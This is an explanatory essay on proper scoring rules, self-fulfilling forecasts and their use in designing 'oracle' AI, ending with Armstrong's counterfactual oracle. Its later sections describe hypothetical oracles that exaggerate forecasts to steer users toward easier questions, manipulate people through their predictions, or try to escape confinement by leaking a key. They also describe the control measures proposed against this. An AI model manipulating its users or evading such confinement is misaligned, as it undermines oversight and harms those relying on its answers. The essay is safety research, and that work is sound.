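Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A favourable forecast makes her supporters complacent, so each point above 50% in the forecast lowers her vote by half a point. If a pollster publishes 60%, she gets 55%. If the pollster corrects the forecast to 55%, she gets 57.5%. But a forecast of about 56.7% lowers her vote by about 3.3 points, to 56.7%, matching the forecast.

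Let $R(x)$ be the vote share that results from publishing the forecast $x$, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct public forecast is a fixed point, where $R(x) = x$. Because a vote share lies between 0 and 1, the difference $R(x) - x$ is at least 0 at $x=0$ and at most 0 at $x=1$. If $R$ is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some $x$ from 0 to 1, so a correct forecast exists. Simon illustrated this with a square and its diagonal, which any unbroken pencil line from the left edge to the right edge must touch. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several quantities that respond to several forecasts at once.

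Votes come in whole numbers, so a real response curve has tiny steps. These hardly matter in a large electorate, where the pollster could still come within a rounding error of a correct forecast, but large jumps do matter. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If it puts the chance of a surge above one half, the government imposes social distancing and prevents the surge. Otherwise the government does nothing and the surge arrives. No forecast from 0% to 100% is therefore correct.

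Grunberg and Modigliani thought that the conditions for a correct public forecast normally held. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, quotes their conclusion that "the major difficulties of predicting in the domain of social phenomena" are those of private prediction. This seems too optimistic. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole response function to find the fixed point, including how far people will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

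The fixed-point argument also gives the forecaster no reason to publish a correct forecast, and more than one forecast may be correct, as with the share price that rises with probability 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the oracle's answer. Rochberg, writing for the RAND Corporation, considered the forecaster's motives. He noted that a forecaster might have little faith in a prediction and care more about its effects, and he asked whether a national leader could carry out policy by making the right prediction at the right time. His list of "predictive agents" included an oracle. He had little evidence that predictions have large effects, however. A review he cited found some signs that election polls and early broadcasts of results slightly affected voting, but no evidence of a large net effect.

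### Outside stakes, risk and the official record

A forecaster may have a stake in an event that she cannot influence. Suppose she owns a crop that rain would damage, so that she will have 50 if it rains and 100 if it stays dry. Suppose also that her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth, which makes an extra dollar worth twice as much to her when it rains. She will accept a slightly lower expected payment in return for collecting more of it on rainy days. If the payments are small compared with her wealth, her best report $r$ satisfies

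$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{value of an extra dollar in rain}}{\text{value of an extra dollar when dry}}.$$

If she believes the probability is 0.7, her true odds are 7 to 3. She reports 14 to 3, or 82%, because she is using the scoring rule as crop insurance.

A client who does not know about the crop cannot tell whether 82% is the forecaster's belief. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, cites a 1988 paper by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler, "Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities", for the general problem. People's choices depend on both their probabilities and their utilities. If the value of money to them varies with the event, nobody can recover their probabilities from their choices without further assumptions about the probabilities or the utilities.

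If every dollar were worth the same to her, the crop would add an amount that depends only on the weather, like the term $k(x)$ in the earlier section, and her best report would stay at 0.7. So a forecaster with linear utility and no influence over the event does best by being honest, whatever her outside stake. If she can influence the event, linear utility no longer guarantees honesty, because she can use her report to bring about the outcome that pays her more.

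Nonlinear utility can give a forecaster reason to misreport even when she has no outside stake in the event. Winkler and Murphy examined this problem in a 1970 paper on nonlinear utility and the probability score. Suppose a client pays one dollar minus the Brier score for a single event, and the forecaster believes the event has a probability of 0.7. If her satisfaction follows the square root of her payment, she does best by reporting about 0.65, because moving towards 0.5 narrows the gap between what she is paid if the event happens and what she is paid if it doesn't. If her satisfaction follows the square of the payment, she does best by reporting 1. A contest with one prize for the top scorer can also encourage exaggeration, because a cautious forecast that comes second earns nothing.

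One remedy is to pay the forecaster in lottery tickets. If she says 0.7, she gets a 91% chance of winning a fixed prize if it rains and a 51% chance if it stays dry. Because she can only win or lose, the shape of her utility curve between those two results doesn't matter, and she maximizes her chance of winning by reporting her true probability, here 0.7. An outside stake could still distort her report if it made the prize worth more to her when it rained. Hanson notes that the remedy works if the lottery's consequences are so extreme that her utility approaches the same upper and lower limits whether or not it rains, which seems hard to arrange.

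In practice, clients seldom go to this trouble. Hanson writes that people use simpler scoring methods widely and successfully in weather forecasting, economic forecasting and risk analysis. This success is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because human forecasters may be honest for other reasons. McCarthy suggested in his letter to Shubik that society may often work better than incentive theory predicts, since people have "a desire to do what is expected of them". A forecaster who reports honestly out of professional habit makes a scoring rule look effective even if she ignores her score.

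The client also needs a reliable record of what happened. Renooij, in *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth*, notes that existing scores, including Brier's, assume that somebody can observe the outcome with certainty. When the record can be wrong, a forecaster does best by reporting the probability she gives to what the record will show. If the rain gauge is wrong on one in ten wet days and one in ten dry days, a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects the gauge to show rain with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so she should report 66%.

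### Market scoring rules and the myopic trader

A client who asks several experts gets several different probabilities and has to combine them. Robin Hanson, an economist, proposed market scoring rules in 2003 to get a single forecast from a group. The client posts a starting probability. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one, on condition that she takes over the previous forecaster's score. If the current report is $r_0$ and she changes it to $r_1$, she receives

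$$S(r_1,x) - S(r_0,x).$$

Suppose the market stands at 0.5 and Ann believes that rain has a probability of 0.7. With the Brier score as a reward, if she moves the market to 0.7, she gains 0.16 if it rains and loses 0.24 if it stays dry, so her expected gain is 0.04. Because she cannot change $S(r_0,x)$, it is another term that depends only on the outcome, so any strictly proper rule remains strictly proper for this one trade.

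The arrangement costs the client little. The next trader, who moves the market to $r_2$, pays the score on Ann's report, and each later trader does the same for the report before his. The scores in the middle therefore cancel, and the client pays only the last report's score minus the first's. If the market starts at 0.5 and uses the Brier score, the client never pays more than 0.25, however many people trade. Hanson favoured the logarithmic rule because, when there are three or more possible outcomes, it is the only one in which a bet on "rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday" never changes the probability of rain on Monday.

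The argument for honesty covers each trade on its own, but a trader may trade more than once. Suppose Ann expects Bob, who knows nothing about the weather, to copy her by pushing the market another 0.1 in whichever direction she moved it. If she honestly moves it from 0.5 to 0.7, she expects to gain 0.04. Bob then pushes it to 0.8, and she expects to gain another 0.01 by moving it back, for a total of 0.05. If she instead first moves it down to 0.3, she expects to lose 0.12 on that trade. Bob then pushes it to 0.2, and she expects to gain 0.25 by moving it to 0.7. Her total is 0.13, most of it at Bob's expense.

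Unlike Ann's trick, some cases do not depend on a gullible rival. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban 2018) describes an expert who gets private clues about a number on Sunday and Tuesday, while the public gets a clue on Monday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount, so anyone with one high clue and one low clue can average them to find the number exactly. If the expert reveals her clue on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of having the answer on Monday. If she conceals it, she has a 75% chance of being able to announce the answer herself on Tuesday, because that is the chance that the three clues include both a high one and a low one. Under the logarithmic score and almost every other rule, she should not tell the truth on Sunday.

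Economists call a trader myopic if she maximizes her gain from the current trade and ignores later ones. Hanson did not use the word in his 2007 paper, but he did consider that people might be "tempted to strategically lie along the way". He argued that repeated scoring should still bring them to common estimates eventually. The word appears in the title of Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami's 2008 paper, "Non-Myopic Strategies in Prediction Markets". In 2011 Chen, Kash and colleagues formally defined the idea in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. They call a market "myopically incentive compatible" if an expert gets the best expected score for a prediction only by reporting her belief, and they warn that this does not guarantee honesty from someone who trades in several rounds. Prediction-market researchers had named the problem about nine years before Armstrong and his co-author proposed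 rewarding an oracle with a proper scoring rule.

A myopic trader ignores how her report will affect later trades on the same question, while a myopic oracle must also ignore how its answer will affect later questions. In both cases, the strictly proper rule gives an incentive for honesty only within a single report.

Whether a scoring rule keeps traders in a market prompt and truthful depends on the information they hold. Ban reports an earlier result that traders will be both under the logarithmic rule if their clues are independent once the outcome is fixed. For normally distributed clues, Ban finds that the logarithmic rule keeps traders truthful when the correlation between their clues is low, while the Brier score never does if they predict repeatedly. Ban proposes shrinking the rewards for later predictions so that traders lose more by waiting than they gain.

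### When the forecast chooses the action

Some forecasters can directly change the event they are forecasting. In 2009 Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo studied prediction markets that give people a reason to do harm, such as a company's internal market on whether a product will launch on time. Suppose an employee thinks the launch has a 70% chance of being on time. Under the Brier score, written as a reward, her expected score for an honest forecast is −0.21. If she can make certain that the launch is late, she can forecast that and score 0, the best possible score.

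As in the share-price example, the company can remove this temptation by adding one point if the launch succeeds, which turns the rule into Savage's $2rx - r^2$. She now expects a score of 0.49 if she honestly forecasts 0.7, and zero if she sabotages the launch. Shi and his coauthors worked out which proper rules never reward a forecaster for making the client worse off. They also found that, in the worst case, the cost of this protection grows in proportion to the number of forecasters, because each needs a sufficient stake in success.

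A client can cause similar trouble by using the forecasts to decide what to do. Hanson had proposed "decision markets", in which traders forecast the result of each possible action and the client takes the one with the best forecast. The client can score only the forecasts for that action, because the other actions are never taken. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market forecast is 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she reports honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she has not improved B's forecast. If she instead corrects A's forecast but pushes B's below 70%, the manager hires A and she profits from the correction.

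Even a single expert with no market to correct can gain by lying. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example of two actions that have 50% and 25% chances of success. The client picks whichever action the expert rates more likely to succeed. The table gives the expert's expected scores, using figures from Boeken and colleagues for the Brier score and the same calculation as Hudson for the logarithmic score.

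| | Forecast for the better action | Forecast for the worse action | Client picks | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 25% | Better action | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Misleading | 20% | 25% | Worse action | 0.19 | −0.56 |

The expert halves the client's chance of success because failure is easier to predict. Her forecast for the action the client takes is honest, and she lies only about the action he doesn't take, so even a complete record of her scored forecasts would not reveal the lie.

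Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats the outcomes symmetrically can prevent this if the client always picks the action with the best forecast. An asymmetric rule can partly prevent it. Under $2rx - r^2$, the expert expects 0.25 if the client takes the better action and 0.0625 if he takes the worse one, so she wants him to take the better one and to know its true probability. She still has no strict incentive to be honest about the action he rejects. The client also has to build his preferred outcome into the rule, which is simple with success and failure but much harder with a long list of outcomes.

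Chen and colleagues found a different way out, in which the client randomizes. He must give every action some chance, however small, and then divide the expert's score by the probability of the action he took. If he takes action $a$ with probability $d_a$, the expert's expected score is

$$\sum_a d_a \times \frac{1}{d_a}\times(\text{expected score of the forecast for } a),$$

and the $d_a$ cancel. She expects the plain sum of her scores for all the actions, whichever one the client favours. In the two-action example, honesty gives her an expected Brier penalty of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. Claiming 20% for the better action raises the total to 0.53, and she gains nothing by steering the client.

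The client has to accept some risk of taking a bad action if he wants strict honesty about every action. If he will never take a particular action, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same score from any given report, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report her own belief. If he takes a bad action with a probability of one in a thousand, he has to multiply its score by a thousand when he takes it, and his worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random and may not know the exact probabilities they are using. For a machine-learning system, very rare actions would also require enormous amounts of training data. Hudson instead proposes joint scoring, which makes forecasters compete against one another.

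In a 2014 article, Chen and the same coauthors also considered asking a single expert to recommend an action without predicting the result of each one. The client gets less information but doesn't have to randomize. Their 2011 analysis leaves out outside payoffs, so it assumes that an expert cares which action the client takes only because it affects her score. The randomized market is still only myopically incentive compatible, so a trader who plans to return can also mislead the others there.

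### Beliefs that change their own truth

Philosophers met a related problem without any client or payment. Many of them use scoring rules to measure how accurate a person's beliefs are, and some argue that rational beliefs are those that do best by this measure. In 2013 Hilary Greaves described a woman who can plainly see a child playing in front of her, while ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten comes out with a probability of one half, but if she is certain that the first child is not there, all ten come out. Her total Brier penalty is at best 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 if she believes the obvious truth, but only 1 if she believes the obvious falsehood, because she is wrong about the first child but can predict the other ten perfectly.

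Most people would say that the woman in Greaves's example ought to believe what she sees. The example has the same structure as the case of the oracle that exaggerates today's forecast to get an easier question tomorrow, except that the woman distorts her belief, while the oracle distorts only its report. Michael Caie, also in 2013, considered claims about a person's own degree of belief, whose truth can change when she changes her mind. He argued that in such cases someone who aims only at accuracy may have to hold beliefs that break the laws of probability.

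## Oracle AI before it had a scoring rule, 2005 to 2016

AI safety writers knew about proper scoring rules for about twelve years before one of them used such a rule to reward an oracle. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005) explained the idea to general readers. Yudkowsky was already writing about the dangers of advanced AI, but this essay was about how to tell a real explanation from an empty one.

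The essay opens with a fable about a teacher who turns around a metal plate standing next to a radiator, so that the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. Physics students who come in afterward suggest air currents or strange patterns in the metal. Yudkowsky objects that these explanations would have fitted any result equally well. A useful theory has to put more probability on some results than on others, and a scoring rule measures how much it put on the result that occurred.

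### Yudkowsky's derivation of the logarithmic score

Yudkowsky imagines a light that flashes red, blue or green, and a player who divides a dollar of play money among the colours. He first tries the farmer's payment from the rain example. With that payment, the player does best by putting the whole dollar on the most likely colour.

Real people don't always find the winning strategy. The essay describes a 1966 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards showed people a random series of cards, 70% of them blue and 30% red, and paid a nickel for each correct guess. Always guessing blue would have been right 70% of the time. The participants guessed blue only about 76% of the time, which gives an accuracy of about 60%. Yudkowsky uses this to show how badly people bet when they think they see patterns. The result also matters for scoring rules, which can motivate honesty only in a forecaster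 who looks for the report with the best expected score.

His first example of a proper rule pays a dollar minus the squared error of the bet on the winning colour. The rule works for a light with two colours, which he leaves readers to check with calculus, but it fails with three. If red, blue and green have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, honest bets earn 60 cents on average, but bets of 61, 36 and 3 cents earn about 61.3 cents. Brier's original score avoids the problem because it adds the squared errors for all classes, including those that did not occur.

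The slip does no damage to the essay, since Yudkowsky drops squared error straight away. He wants a rule that gives the same total whether the experimenter scores two flashes separately or as a single combined result. Say the player gives green a 60% chance on the first flash and then, after seeing green, gives blue a 25% chance on the second. She has in effect given "green, then blue" a probability of 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%. If $f(p)$ is the score for having given probability $p$ to what happened, he requires that $f(0.15) = f(0.6) + f(0.25)$, and in general that

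$$f(pq) = f(p) + f(q).$$

Squared error does not satisfy this. If a player gives 50% to the winning colour on each of two flashes, her total penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when the experimenter scores the flashes separately. When he scores them together, she has given 25% to the combined result, and her penalty is 0.75² = 0.5625.

Yudkowsky writes that the logarithm is the only possible rule but doesn't give the steps. Setting $q = 1$ shows that $f(1) = 0$, so a player who was certain of the right answer scores zero. If we choose the unit so that $f(1/2) = -1$, then $f(1/4) = -2$ and $f(1/8) = -3$. Since 1/2 is the square of about 0.71, the score for 0.71 must be about −1/2, and other roots and powers fix the score at probabilities as close together as we like. If a small change in the forecast can make only a small change in the score, the scores in between are fixed too, and $f(p)$ must be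 the base-2 logarithm of $p$. A different unit multiplies every score by the same constant.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill had derived the same formula in 1966 by requiring that honest answers earn the best expected score. Yudkowsky's requirement concerns only how scores are tallied, so he has to check separately that the resulting rule is proper, which it is.

The essay also shows why the rule rewards more than modesty. Someone who knows nothing about ten yes-or-no questions can say 50% each time and be perfectly calibrated, meaning that what she calls 50% likely happens half the time. She scores −10 bits. Someone who gives each of her favoured answers 90% and gets eight right is overconfident but still scores better, at −7.9 bits. With 80% for each, she would have scored −7.2.

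Because the scores add up, they can be totaled over a lifetime, and near the end of the essay Yudkowsky invents a joke religion whose believers care only about that total. A believer who gives each sunrise a 99.9% chance loses about half a bit a year, even if the sun always rises. Yudkowsky tells the believers that they "cannot game the system", but then admits that they could do so by dying young or, if the religion forbids that, by avoiding every situation whose outcome they might not know.

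The joke works because an honest forecaster expects to lose one bit on every coin toss and nothing on a certainty. Anyone who wants the highest total score therefore has a reason to seek out easy questions, even if she answers every question honestly. An oracle would exploit this weakness by steering its users towards easier questions. In 2005 it was an aside about how a person might live, in an essay unrelated to rewarding an AI for its answers.

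### How the idea could have reached oracle designers

Yudkowsky calls "proper scoring rule" a standard term and gives no source for it. His reference list contains nothing by Brier, Good, McCarthy, Savage or Murphy. It includes a 2002 chapter by J. Frank Yates and colleagues, which he quotes on the difference between calibration and the ability to tell true answers from false ones. So he had read at least some of the research on human probability judgment, which had used scoring rules for decades. But he could have learned the rules in many places.

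In *Thinking inside the box*, their 2012 paper on oracle AI, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thank Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, the inventor of market scoring rules, for their help, but don't specify what either contributed. Hanson and Yudkowsky had both written for the blog Overcoming Bias since 2006, with support from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worked.

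So the authors had probably heard of proper scoring rules by 2012, but it would be a guess to say that anyone suggested using one to reward an oracle. Hanson might equally have commented on the economics of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky had his own reasons to care about confined AI. The 2012 paper cites his 2002 AI-box experiment, a role-playing game in which one person pretends to be an AI locked in a computer and tries to talk another person into releasing it.

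### Resets, discount rates and indifference in the 2012 paper

The wiki of LessWrong, a website about rationality and AI, credits Nick Bostrom with the term "oracle AI". The 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box: Controlling and Using an Oracle AI* discusses how to confine such a system physically, how it might win over the people overseeing it, and which questions would be safe to ask.

The authors spend less time on how to grade the answers. In section 2.3 they leave the measure of accuracy open, and suggest that the oracle could report a probability when asked whether something will happen. The designer would still have to choose a formula, and an improper one, such as the farmer's payment, would encourage the oracle to exaggerate. Since the designer can't see what the oracle believes, he may not notice that he has chosen badly.

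The paper also proposes several ways to stop an oracle from manipulating people. One, which it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, is to reset the oracle to an earlier state after each answer, so that it cannot remember what it said last time or continue a plan it began then.

Resetting an oracle erases its memory but doesn't change its goal. In the earlier example, the oracle exaggerated the chance of rain so that its users would ask an easier question the next day. The users still remember the forecast after a reset, so the exaggeration still gets tomorrow's oracle an easy question. If today's oracle's goal includes tomorrow's score, it still has a reason to exaggerate.

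The suggested high discount rate instead changes the oracle's preferences, making a reward or penalty count for less the later it arrives. If the oracle multiplies tomorrow's penalty by $d$, a number between 0 and 1, it expects a total Brier penalty of $0.21 + 0.25d$ for being honest and $0.25 + 0.01d$ for exaggerating. Honesty is better when $d$ is less than one sixth, so an oracle with a high enough discount rate will not tell this particular lie.

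The paper did not treat a high discount rate as secure. One difficulty is that the oracle might still lie, but by less. In the rain example, suppose every 0.1 the oracle adds to today's forecast lowers tomorrow's expected penalty by 0.02. Exaggerating by $e$ then adds $e^2$ to today's expected penalty and lowers tomorrow's by $0.2e$. If the oracle gives tomorrow's penalty a weight of $d$ relative to today's, that reduction counts as $0.2de$ now, and its best choice is $e = 0.1d$. An oracle that counts tomorrow at a tenth of today will therefore report 0.71 instead of 0.70. Small misreports barely raise the expected Brier penalty, so the distortion disappears only when $d$ is zero.

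A discount rate also offers little protection against very large rewards. If each day of delay cuts a reward's value by nine tenths, a reward that arrives in a week counts for a ten-millionth of its undiscounted value. But an oracle that expected to gain control of its own reward within a week might expect to set it far more than ten million times higher.

A myopic oracle is one for which $d$ is exactly zero. The 2012 paper came close to this idea with the reset and the discount rate, both of which discourage an oracle from planning across several answers. But these measures were meant to protect against a scheming machine, and the paper had not yet adopted a scoring rule that would need them to encourage honesty. Chen and colleagues had already connected myopia to honest reporting under scoring rules in 2011, for human traders.

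The paper's third idea was to make the oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answers, by adjusting its goals so that it expects the same value from any given answer whether people read it or not. The oracle then has nothing to gain from influencing its readers, so it picks the answer that would be best if nobody read it. This removes more incentives for manipulation than a discount rate does, because the oracle has no reason to steer tomorrow's question or to push up a share price to make today's question easier. Such an oracle is harder to build, though, because the designer must be able to rewrite its goals precisely.

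### Fallenstein's tennis player

Around 2014, Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether an agent whose goal is to answer as many questions truthfully as possible would manipulate people into asking easier ones. To study this kind of incentive, Fallenstein described an AI that has to predict ten tennis matches by the same player.

Before the first match, the AI announces whether the player will win or lose each of the ten matches. It gets a point for each correct prediction. The player normally has a 75% chance of winning each match. But if the AI has predicted ten losses, the player sees this after two matches, loses heart and is certain to lose the other eight.

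If the AI predicts ten wins, its expected score is 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 points. If it predicts ten losses, its expected score is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 points from the first two matches plus 8 from the rest, or 8.5 in total. It therefore predicts ten losses, even though it considers the player likely to win each of the first two matches. It scores one point less on average in those two matches than if it had predicted wins, but gains more overall because a forecast of ten losses makes the other eight completely predictable.

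Write $p$ for the list of predictions, $O$ for the results, and $E_p$ for the average over the results that the AI expects if it announces $p$. The AI chooses $p$ to maximize

$$E_p[\text{score}(p, O)].$$

The prediction appears twice in this formula. Inside the brackets, it is the list that somebody compares with the results. In the subscript, it is an event in the world that affects how the player performs. Fallenstein's proposal was to let the AI optimize only the prediction inside the brackets. The AI would look for a list $p^*$ that does at least as well as every other list $p$, given the results that follow from announcing $p^*$:

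$$E_{p^*}[\text{score}(p^*, O)] \ge E_{p^*}[\text{score}(p, O)].$$

The table shows results for three lists. The third column gives the score the AI expects if it announces the list, and the last column gives the best score anyone could get by predicting the same matches without influencing the player.

| AI announces | Effect on the player | AI's expected score | Best possible prediction of the same matches |
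|---|---|---|---|
| Ten losses | Certain to lose the last eight | 8.5 | Two wins, then eight losses (9.5) |
| Two wins, then eight losses | None | 3.5 | Ten wins (7.5) |
| Ten wins | None | 7.5 | Ten wins (7.5) |

Only the prediction of ten wins passes the test. The prediction of ten losses fails because, taking the player's collapse as given, the AI could have scored higher by predicting wins in the first two matches. The AI that follows Fallenstein's rule scores 7.5 instead of the manipulative AI's 8.5, but it does not manipulate the player.

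The list that passes is a fixed point, as are Grunberg and Modigliani's correct public forecasts. Their argument did not include a reason for a forecaster to publish such a forecast. Fallenstein made finding a fixed point part of the AI's goal, hoping to remove its motive to influence anyone.

Fallenstein explained why this might work by imagining one machine on Earth and another on the Moon. The player sees only what the Earth machine announces. The Moon machine observes the matches and tries to predict them, but cannot affect them. The Earth machine has the Moon machine's program, computes what the Moon machine will predict, and announces that prediction. If the Moon machine follows causal decision theory, which judges a choice by what it causes, it will treat the player's results as fixed and try to match them.

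A Moon machine that followed updateless decision theory would choose ten losses after all. Under this theory, an agent also takes into account that others may have predicted its choice and acted on the prediction, as the Earth machine does when it copies the Moon machine. The proposal therefore depends on how the AI makes decisions as well as on how people score it.

Fallenstein presented the idea as worth investigating, not as a known solution. One difficulty was that there might be no fixed point. For example, a contrary player might win whenever the AI predicts a loss and lose whenever it predicts a win, so no definite prediction comes true. Fallenstein proposed letting both machines choose at random, each drawing independently from the same set of probabilities. A solution then always exists, for the same reason that games always have an equilibrium if the players may randomize. With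 the contrary player, each machine predicts a win or a loss with equal probability. The Moon machine is right half the time, which is the best it can do, but the prediction the player sees is always wrong, so the solution is useless to anyone who reads the forecast.

Fallenstein also worried that in many realistic cases the only fixed points might be manipulative. If the player in the tennis example also lost heart on seeing two predicted wins followed by eight losses, that list would become a second fixed point, with an expected score of 9.5. The rule does not specify which fixed point to choose. Fallenstein suggested breaking ties arbitrarily, for example by alphabetical order, which could select the list that causes the losses.

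One reader questioned whether "non-manipulative" always has a meaning. Suppose someone will choose box A if the AI predicts A and box B if it predicts B. Either prediction would come true, so the AI can't avoid making the choice for him. This is a good objection to any rule that only requires a prediction to be accurate once people have heard it. Such a rule can exclude a prediction of ten losses, which doesn't match the results it produces, but it can't determine which of two self-fulfilling predictions the AI should make.

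Fallenstein's score counts correct calls, so it doesn't elicit probabilities. The AI predicts a win whether it thinks the player has a 75% chance or a 99% chance. A strictly proper rule would get the AI to state the probability, but would not stop it from upsetting the player. Forecasts of 75% for all ten matches have an expected Brier penalty of 1.875. If eight forecasts of 0% would discourage the player so much that she lost those eight matches, the AI could honestly forecast 75% for the first two matches and 0% for the rest, with an expected penalty of only 0.375.

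### The scrubber

Stuart Armstrong replied that the tennis problem had a much simpler solution. Before anyone sees the AI's message, it passes through a "scrubber", a random device with a tiny chance of erasing it. The AI's goal is to be as accurate as possible when the scrubber erases the message. Because erasure is so unlikely, people nearly always read the prediction.

If the scrubber erases the predictions, they can't discourage the player, so she has a 75% chance of winning each match. The AI therefore expects 7.5 points for predicting ten wins and 2.5 for predicting ten losses. It predicts ten wins, and the player then reads a forecast that the AI did not choose for its effect on her.

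The device would have no effect if the AI maximized its average score. With one message in a thousand erased, ten losses would still average 0.999 × 8.5 + 0.001 × 2.5 = 8.494 points, compared with 7.5 for ten wins. For the device to work, the AI has to ignore every case in which people read its message. Armstrong noted that indifference, which he and his coauthors had discussed in 2012, could have a similar effect.

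Armstrong proposed a new way to meet the independence condition. McCarthy and later economists had assumed that the forecaster could not influence the event. Armstrong's proposal was to design the setup so that, in the only cases that count toward the AI's objective, its report has no effect. This also avoided the search for fixed points, since the AI only has to predict what will happen if its message disappears.

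The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. In the earlier election example, an AI with a scrubber would give an honest, non-manipulative forecast of 60% of the vote for the candidate, but she would get 55% if a newspaper printed it.

A commenter thought that Armstrong's idea mostly worked, provided that people behaved sensibly when a message failed to arrive. If they panicked, for example, the AI would accurately predict the results of the panic, and everyone who read the prediction would learn about a situation they weren't in.

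The commenter proposed a chain of oracles as a remedy. Oracle 0 gives no answer, and each later oracle predicts what would happen if the one before it were answering instead. In the election example, oracle 1 predicts 60%, the result when oracle 0 gives no answer. Oracle 2 predicts 55%, the result of publishing 60%. Oracle 3 predicts 57.5%, oracle 4 predicts 56.25%, and the answers converge on the correct public forecast of about 56.7%. This works well for the election, but the commenter pointed out that with a long chain nobody would know in advance which fixed point the answers would approach. The commenter suggested stopping early and picking the oracle at random from the first few, with oracle 3 the most likely choice.

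### From an unread answer to three oracle designs

Armstrong (2015), in *Optimiser to Oracle*, used the unread answer in a design that needs no measure of accuracy. He started with an AI that tries to maximize whatever quantity its designers choose, and asked how to make it answer truthfully whether some event would raise the expected value of that quantity by more than a given amount.

For instance, a farmer might want to know whether rain tomorrow would add more than 20 to the value of his crop. The AI can answer only yes or no. The designers give it the goal of maximizing the value of the crop, minus 20 if it answers yes. They then alter the goal so that the AI acts as if it were certain that it will rain if and only if it answers yes, and that nobody will ever record its answer. If the AI expects the crop to be worth 100 with rain and 70 without, a yes gives 100 − 20 = 80 and a no gives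 70, so it says yes. If the deduction were 40, a yes would give only 60 and it would say no. By asking again with different deductions, the farmer could find out that rain would add 30.

In 1956, McCarthy proposed selling the weatherman the client's business so that the two would want the same thing. Armstrong's method is similar, in that the AI tells the truth because it behaves like an owner of the crop who can choose the weather. Nobody has to check the answer against what happened, and Armstrong pointed out that the method works without a definition of "truth". But it requires the power to give the AI any goal and to alter that goal exactly. A client who pays for forecasts doesn't need that power, because he can offer the forecaster money without knowing what else she wants. Armstrong also assumed that the AI was confined and could not make bargains with distant agents by predicting their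 behaviour.

In *Three Oracle designs*, published on 20 July 2016, Armstrong announced a first draft of a paper called "Good and safe uses of AI Oracles". He described two challenges: keeping an oracle from manipulating people with its answers, and getting answers that are accurate and useful. The draft offered three designs, all of which he argued were safe if people followed the procedures. He said two of them, the Counterfactually Unread Agent and the Verified Selective Agent, would stay safe even if the builders made small mistakes, but the Virtual-world Time-bounded Agent would not.

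Armstrong promised accurate answers in his summary of the draft but did not mention a scoring rule. A year later, the July 2017 version, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017), used a proper scoring rule to reward the oracle when its answer went unread, and cited Gneiting and Raftery.

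## The counterfactual oracle and its scoring rule, 2017 to 2018

Armstrong's scrubber erased an AI's message on rare, random occasions, and the AI tried to be accurate only on those occasions. By the end of 2017, Armstrong had turned this idea into a formula for an oracle's reward that included a proper scoring rule. Xavier O'Rorke joined him as co-author of the June 2018 version.

The paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape from the computer that confines it. Some argument would persuade Alice, who consults the oracle, to let it out, but nobody knows how long that argument would have to be. Armstrong replaces the argument with a secret key, K, of unknown length, so that he doesn't have to model Alice's gullibility. An eavesdropper, Eve, sees every message Alice receives, and the oracle gets the highest possible reward if Eve learns K. The problem is to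 get useful answers for Alice without giving the oracle a reason to hide K in them.

The paper also assumes that the oracle gives one answer per episode and "only wants to maximise reward within one episode". An episode starts when Alice asks her question and ends when the oracle has received whatever reward it will get for its answer.

### The reward for an unread answer

Let $F$ be the quantity Alice asks about, such as a company's profit next year, and let $o$ be the oracle's answer. Let $E$ be the erasure event, and let $I_E$ be 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. The oracle's reward is

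$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule.

Usually no erasure occurs. The oracle then gets a reward of zero, and Alice reads the answer only after the episode ends. Eve may learn K from it, but by then the oracle can no longer receive any reward. If erasure occurs, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, follows $F$ through a source Alice specified in advance, and gives the oracle its score as the reward once the value is known.

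To find the oracle's best answer, write $m$ for the value of $F$ that it expects if erasure occurs. Armstrong uses Savage's convex-function form of the scoring rule, so the expected reward is

$$P(E)\,\big[g(o) + (m-o)\,g'(o)\big].$$

An answer that nobody reads can't affect $F$, so $m$ is the same for every $o$. The expression in brackets is then the expected score of an ordinary forecaster who believes $m$, and it is highest at $o = m$. The factor $P(E)$ makes the expected reward smaller without changing which answer is best. So the oracle reports what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer, even though Alice usually does read it.

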